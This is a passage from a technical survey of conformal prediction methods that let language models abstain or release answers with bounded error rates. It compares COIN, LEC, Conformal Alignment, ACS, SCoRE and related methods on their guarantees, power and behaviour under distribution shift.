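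Much of the reported gap probably comes from how Wang and colleagues compute power. They average it over 100 random splits of the data, but count it as zero in any split where the observed error rate is not below the target. Conformal Alignment controls errors only on average, so its error rate can exceed the target in about half of all splits without breaking its guarantee. If it selected 98% of the acceptable answers in every split but exceeded the target in half of them, its reported power would be about 0.49.

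Another of their results shows how much the scoring matters. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, a version of COIN based on Hoeffding's inequality had a power of 0.92, against 0.79 for the Clopper-Pearson version. Hoeffding's inequality always gives a higher limit on the error rate, so the version using it can't have a looser threshold or select any additional answers. Its power can be higher only because fewer of its splits counted as zero.

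COIN still has the advantages of handling questions one at a time and protecting users against most unlucky calibration sets. But the experiment doesn't show that it finds more of the acceptable answers than Conformal Alignment does.

### Bounding selective risk on average

COIN's caution has a cost, and a later method with the same first author tries to avoid it. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, aim to bound selective risk on average over calibration sets. Their rule takes the loosest threshold at which

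$$\text{wrong answers accepted} \le \alpha \times \text{answers accepted} - 1$$

where both counts come from the calibration set. At a 15% target, this allows 14 errors among 100 accepted answers, the same as Conformal Alignment in the comparison above. Among 1,000 answers it allows 149, while a Clopper-Pearson bound allows about 130.

On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% target, LEC had a power of 0.72 and a Clopper-Pearson bound had 0.62, while the Hoeffding version gave no usable threshold. These are ordinary averages, with no splits set to zero, and the Hoeffding version now comes last, as the theory predicts. The main experiments don't include Conformal Alignment, but its power would probably be close to LEC's if both used the same scores, because their rules allow similar numbers of errors.

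LEC can also pass a question to a second model when the first is too uncertain. On CommonsenseQA at a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.1-8B together released 1,610 correct answers. LLaMA alone released 1,579, so the main benefit of the pairing was that Qwen, the smaller model, handled about half of the accepted questions.

Wang and colleagues present LEC's guarantee as exact for calibration sets of any size. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, object that the standard theorem of conformal risk control cannot support this claim, because the theorem requires a loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold rises. In LEC's condition, withholding a wrong answer lowers the loss, but withholding a correct one raises it.

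LEC's guarantee can't hold for every model and score. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, the target is 10%, and the uncertainty score is pure noise. Every released answer then has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the only way to meet the target is to release nothing. But LEC releases answers whenever the ten calibration answers with the lowest uncertainty are all correct, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With useful scores the practical effect seems small, since the average error rate stayed below the target in LEC's own experiments.

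Lin and Dong also require the condition to hold at all stricter thresholds, and claim control only as the calibration set grows without limit. In their tests at a 15% target, LEC exceeded the target in 18–27% of random splits, their method in 7–14%, and a Clopper-Pearson bound in 1–3%. These figures are hard to rely on because, when they removed the extra requirement from their method, it exceeded the target in 65–72% of splits, far more often than LEC, even though the resulting rule is almost identical to LEC's.

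### Fixing the answer rate instead

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticize Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for bounding the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong, because users can see whether it answered and want to know how likely that answer is to be right. Their own method instead lets the user choose the share of questions the system answers, and uses the calibration set to compute a lower bound on the share of released answers that are correct.

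The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is right on half of the calibration questions, the user wants answers to 40% of all questions, and 70% of the correct answers fall within that 40%. The share of correct answers among those released is then about 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 88%. A correction for the size of the calibration set lowers this share slightly.

Xu and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the formula uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set in place of its true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the measured accuracy can easily be off by five percentage points, so the result is closer to an estimate than a strict bound.

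Their other contribution is a better confidence score. It measures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the text, and whether the result resembles the representations behind earlier correct answers. Computing it requires access to the model's internals. Across six datasets, the score gave the highest average share of correct answers among those released, but that share was only 75%, with small models of three to eight billion parameters.

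### How much a system must withhold

Even a perfect confidence score can't avoid abstention if the model is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, α the target for selective risk, and p the share of questions the system answers. Wrong answers are either released or withheld. Released ones make up at most αp of all questions, and withheld ones at most 1 − p, so

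$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

On TriviaQA, five open models were wrong 44% of the time on average. To keep wrong answers to 10% of those it releases, a system must withhold at least 38% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 559 are right and 441 wrong. The best possible system releases all 559 right answers and 62 wrong ones, and withholds the other 379. On NQ Open, a harder set of questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so a system must withhold at least 78%.

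Only a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one can reach this minimum. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, OPT-13B got about half of the TriviaQA questions wrong. At a 5% target the minimum is about 47%, so a perfect predictor could have released roughly half of the answers. Conformal Alignment released almost none, which means the predictor and the small calibration set limited it more than the model's accuracy did.

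The minimum also depends on the correctness criterion. Kotte counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference exactly, so some of the 44% marked wrong were probably correct answers in different words. A looser criterion would lower both μ and the minimum.

### When the questions change

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In the 16 transfers where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target, the fixed thresholds missed the target 14 times. The guarantee doesn't cover these transfers, because the calibration questions and the new ones aren't exchangeable.

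Kotte then tried adjusting the threshold after each answer, using feedback on whether the answer was right. This also missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes tested, though it helped when the data changed gradually. The failure is hard to interpret because the update formula in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which would make the system release more answers. A separate monitor with full feedback did better. It certified none of the 16 transfers, while still releasing 65–97% of answers on data where the target was achievable. However, full feedback requires the correct answer to every question, including those the system declined.

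## Research that extends Conformal Alignment

Conformal Alignment requires the user to choose the alignment predictor, the batch, the pass-or-fail criterion and the error target in advance. Later methods relax these requirements. Most of them extend conformal selection in general, so language models are often one test case alongside drug discovery or recruitment, and are sometimes absent from the experiments.

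### Reusing data and changing the predictor

Conformal Alignment uses each reference example either for training the alignment predictor or for calibration, but not both. If examples are scarce, the predictor is poorly trained or the calibration set is small. *ACS* (adaptive conformal selection), by Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), lets calibration examples also be used for training during selection. Three of its four authors also developed Conformal Alignment.

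ACS builds on a different way of running the original rule. Mix the n calibration outputs with the m new ones, rank them all by predicted score, and discard them one at a time, starting with the lowest. After each step, estimate the share of bad outputs among the new outputs that are left:

$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration outputs left}}{\text{number of new outputs left}}$$

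The procedure stops as soon as the estimate is no higher than the target α, and it selects the remaining new outputs. In the earlier example, with 19 calibration outputs and five new ones, it stops when A, B and C remain alongside two bad calibration outputs. The estimate is then 5/20 × 3/3, or 25%, the same level at which these three outputs entered the selection before.

The original rule fixes the ranking at the start. ACS lets the analyst change the order of the remaining outputs after every step, using only this information:

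- everything known about the discarded outputs, including the labels of those from the calibration set
- all the good calibration outputs, discarded or not
- the features of every remaining output
- how many bad calibration outputs and how many new outputs remain.

The analyst is not allowed to see which of the remaining outputs are bad calibration outputs and which are new. Otherwise, the analyst could discard the bad calibration outputs first, which would lower the estimate without removing any bad new outputs.

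Under this restriction, the next bad output discarded is equally likely to be any of the bad ones left. Suppose three bad calibration outputs and three bad new outputs remain. The proof tracks the number of bad new outputs divided by one plus the number of bad calibration outputs, which is 3/4 here. Discarding a bad calibration output raises this ratio to 3/3, and discarding a bad new output lowers it to 2/4. Both are equally likely, so the average stays at 3/4. The analyst therefore can't push the FDR above α by reordering the outputs or by waiting for a favorable point to stop.

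The analyst can use this freedom to retrain the predictor, switch model types or favor outputs that differ from one another. ACS can also learn from experts who label the discarded outputs. For example, a radiologist could start with the least promising reports, and each label would help rank the rest.

Gui and colleagues compared ACS with ordinary conformal selection on TriviaQA, CoQA and the chest X-ray reports, using the same language models as the 2024 paper. They tested batches of 1,000 outputs with 100, 500 or 1,000 reference examples. Over 200 runs, both methods kept the FDR at the target. ACS had higher power, and expert labels raised it further. The gains were largest with 100 reference examples and a predictor that needs a lot of data.

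The data split helped ACS. Only 10% of the reference examples trained the initial predictor, compared with 50% in the 2024 paper. With 100 examples, conformal selection trained on only ten, while ACS could add more as it ran. ACS also had higher power in simulations that split the data evenly between training and calibration, so the advantage is real, but it is probably smaller with the 2024 split.

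ACS also keeps the minimum selection size. With 100 reference examples, 70 were left for calibration, so at a 10% target ACS had to select either none of the 1,000 outputs or at least 141.

### Questions that arrive one at a time

ACS still needs the whole batch at the start. Rerunning the Benjamini-Hochberg rule whenever a question arrives doesn't solve this, because a later run can drop an answer that has already been released. For example, at a 10% target, the rule selects a lone answer with a p-value of 0.10, but drops it if the next answer has a p-value of 0.20.

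*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* presents a method that can release a withheld answer later but never withdraws a released one. In hypothesis testing, selecting an answer means rejecting the hypothesis that it is bad, hence the title. The method gives the t-th question a fixed weight γₜ, and the weights sum to at most 1. It finds the largest k for which at least k answers have p-values no higher than kαγₜ, and selects those answers. Because k never decreases as questions arrive, selected answers stay selected. The FDR is at most α at every point in the stream, provided the data are exchangeable.

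In the main experiments, the weights start at 0.01 and shrink by 1% from each question to the next. At a 10% target and with k = 20, the first question needs a p-value of at most 0.02, and the 200th at most 0.0027. In a batch of 200, the ordinary rule would set the limit at 0.01 for both. Because late questions face a much stricter limit, these weights are a poor fit for a service that runs indefinitely.

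The language-model test used LLaMA-2-13B-chat, with 400 examples to train the predictor, 400 for calibration and streams of 200 questions. On TriviaQA, the average share of bad answers over 100 runs was below every target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. The growing k increased power on recruitment data. After 200 applicants, the method had a power of about 0.8, while a rule that compares each p-value with αγ, and so gets no benefit from earlier selections, had a power of 0.1.

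This method receives no feedback on whether its answers were right. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses such feedback when it exists. In its framework, each decision uses up part of an error allowance, and each selection adds to the allowance. If feedback shows that an output was good, the framework restores the amount used on it, because selecting that output could not have been an error, and can then be more lenient with later outputs. In the conformal version, every output that proves to be bad also joins the calibration set.

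The guarantee for the conformal version is on the marginal FDR, not the FDR:

$$\text{marginal FDR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of bad outputs selected}]}{\mathbb{E}[\max(1,\ \text{number of outputs selected})]}$$

This measure lies between FDR and selective risk. In the earlier example of two equally likely batches, one with a single wrong answer and one with 99 right ones, the measure is 1%, like the selective risk. In the example where every output is bad, it is 10%, like the FDR. Lu and colleagues leave open whether their method also controls the FDR.

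Even this guarantee covers only a conservative variant, in which a selection adds to the allowance only if it turns out to be bad. The main tests on real data used less conservative variants that have no such proof. On recruitment data with a 30% target, one of these variants found 31% of the suitable candidates, while each existing method found less than 1%. However, the new variants chose among three prediction models based on past results, whereas two of the three existing methods used a model picked at random at each step. Feedback on the thresholds therefore explains only part of the gap.

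Lu and colleagues cite Conformal Alignment and mention real-time checks on language models as a motivation, but their four real datasets concern job candidates, diabetes, incomes and aircraft noise. Their theorem also assumes that the truth about every output, released or withheld, is known before the next decision. A company that could check every answer that quickly would have little need for a selection method. The method makes more sense where the truth soon becomes known without a separate check, as when a software fix either works or fails.

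### From pass or fail to degrees of error

The 2024 X-ray criterion makes no distinction between three wrong labels and fourteen. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, replace the verdict with a loss L between 0 for a perfect output and 1 for the worst possible one. Their method, SCoRE, uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a number E ≥ 0 that the method computes for each new output without knowing its loss, and that satisfies

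$$\mathbb{E}[L \times E] \le 1$$

where the first symbol is the expectation. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the loss is small. Suppose a system releases an output only if E is at least 1/α, which is 10 for a 10% target. Then αE is at least 1 for every released output, so its loss is at most α × L × E. Withheld outputs add no loss. The expected loss from releasing outputs is therefore at most α.

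To construct an e-value, SCoRE sets a cutoff on the predicted loss, using a rule that treats calibration and new outputs alike. It then adds up the actual losses of those outputs, among the n calibration outputs and the new one, that fall below the cutoff. The e-value is n + 1 divided by this total, or zero if the new output is above the cutoff. L × E is therefore n + 1 times the new output's share of the total loss. The shares of all n + 1 outputs sum to at most 1 and, by exchangeability, have the same expected value. Each expected share is then at most 1/(n + 1), so L × E averages at most 1. Because the new output's loss is unknown, SCoRE considers every value from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest e-value.

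Bai and Jin bound two kinds of risk:

- **Marginal deployment risk** is the expected loss per question, with withheld outputs counted as zero. With pass-or-fail losses it equals the marginal error rate, and SCoRE's rule is the same as conformal risk control, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used for abstention.
- **Selective deployment risk** is the expected value of the average loss among the outputs released from a batch. To bound it, SCoRE sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and selects the top k, for the largest k at which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk).

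If the loss L is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, selective deployment risk is the FDR. SCoRE then selects the same outputs as conformal selection, and therefore as Conformal Alignment, provided it sets the unknown loss to 1 and does not also try values between 0 and 1.

A graded loss gives more information than a pass-or-fail verdict, but a low average can still include serious errors. With a 5% limit on the average loss, 95 of 100 released reports could be perfect and the other five completely wrong. A hospital can reduce this problem by assigning a higher loss to dangerous mistakes.

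The language-model test used the X-ray report generator from the 2024 paper. The loss was a weighted sum of the findings that a report missed or wrongly added. With 200 reports to train the predictors, 100 for calibration and 200 in each batch, both risks stayed close to their targets on average over 100 runs. Bai and Jin also tried to favor reports with more correct definite findings by ranking them on predicted loss relative to predicted usefulness. This made little difference, probably because it hardly changed the ranking.

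The SCoRE paper compares its method with others only in simulations, where rules based on general concentration inequalities released far fewer outputs than SCoRE. As with COIN, part of that difference arises because those rules are designed to give a stronger guarantee, one that holds with high probability.

SCoRE can also handle some differences between the calibration data and the new batch. If intensive-care patients make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of the batch, each of their reports gets a weight of 3 and every other report a weight of about 0.78. The guarantee is exact if the weights are known, but if the user estimates them, it holds only in the limit of large samples and accurate estimates. Bai and Jin tested this extension on drug data and simulations, not on language models. The extension assumes that only the mix of inputs changes. A company that switches to a new language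 model therefore can't keep its old calibration losses, because the new model would make different errors on the same inputs.

### The errors in one batch, and targets chosen later

Song and colleagues bound the share of errors in a single batch using the known joint distribution of ranks among exchangeable outputs, which depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch. They can therefore simulate the p-values of bad outputs from random numbers, without using the language model. From many simulations, they derive a curve that, with 90% probability, lies above the share of such p-values at every cutoff simultaneously.

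Suppose the curve for a batch of 500 outputs is at 3.5% for a cutoff of 0.02. Then at most 17 bad outputs have p-values of 0.02 or less. If 100 outputs in total have p-values that low, at most 17% of them are bad. On average, no more than 10 bad outputs would have p-values that low, but the limit is 17 because the bound has to hold for nearly every batch. Song and colleagues tested their selection bounds on DAVIS, a dataset of drugs and their biological targets. Their bounds were tighter there than one adapted from earlier work.

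*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) lets the user choose the error level after seeing the data. The method produces a series of possible selections, each with an estimate of its share of bad outputs. If a company's reviewers can check only 300 of 1,000 outputs, the company can look for a selection of at least 700 to use unchecked and see what error level to expect.

SCoRE's selection rule shows how such estimates can work. The top k outputs pass at any target down to m divided by k times the k-th largest e-value, so this lowest target can serve as the estimate. But SCoRE's own e-values depend on a level fixed in advance. Zhu and Simeone use e-values that don't, and prove that

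$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{actual share of bad outputs}}{\text{estimated share}}\right] \le 1$$

This holds however the user chooses among the selections. Zhu and Simeone take it to mean that the average estimate is approximately an upper bound on the FDR. The approximation is good if the estimates vary little from batch to batch, but it can fail if they vary a lot. Suppose half of all batches have an estimate of 10% and no errors, and the other half have an estimate of 40% and an actual error share of 80%. The ratio of actual to estimated share averages 1, which satisfies the theorem, but the FDR is 40% and the average estimate is only 25%.

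The method met the users' size requirements in tests on three synthetic settings and three real datasets. Its motivating examples are drug discovery, genomics and the choice of input variables for machine learning, not language models.

### Labeling data and judging pairs of answers

Bai and Jin mention automatic labeling as a use for selective prediction. A model labels a dataset, the system accepts the labels it identifies as reliable, and people label the rest. Conformal Alignment fits this task unchanged if a label counts as correct when it agrees with a human annotator's. If it accepts 60% of the labels at an FDR of 10%, and the human labels are all correct, about 6% of the labels in the finished dataset are wrong.

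Language models also judge which of two answers is better, often to compare two other models. The criterion could again be agreement with a human, but a 10% FDR target may be too loose here, because the FDR limits how many verdicts are wrong but not which model the errors favor. Suppose the accepted verdicts favor model A over model B by 550 to 450. About 100 of them may be wrong, and if all the errors favor A, people would have preferred B by 550 to 450. The errors could lean toward A if, for instance, the judge favors long answers and A writes longer ones.
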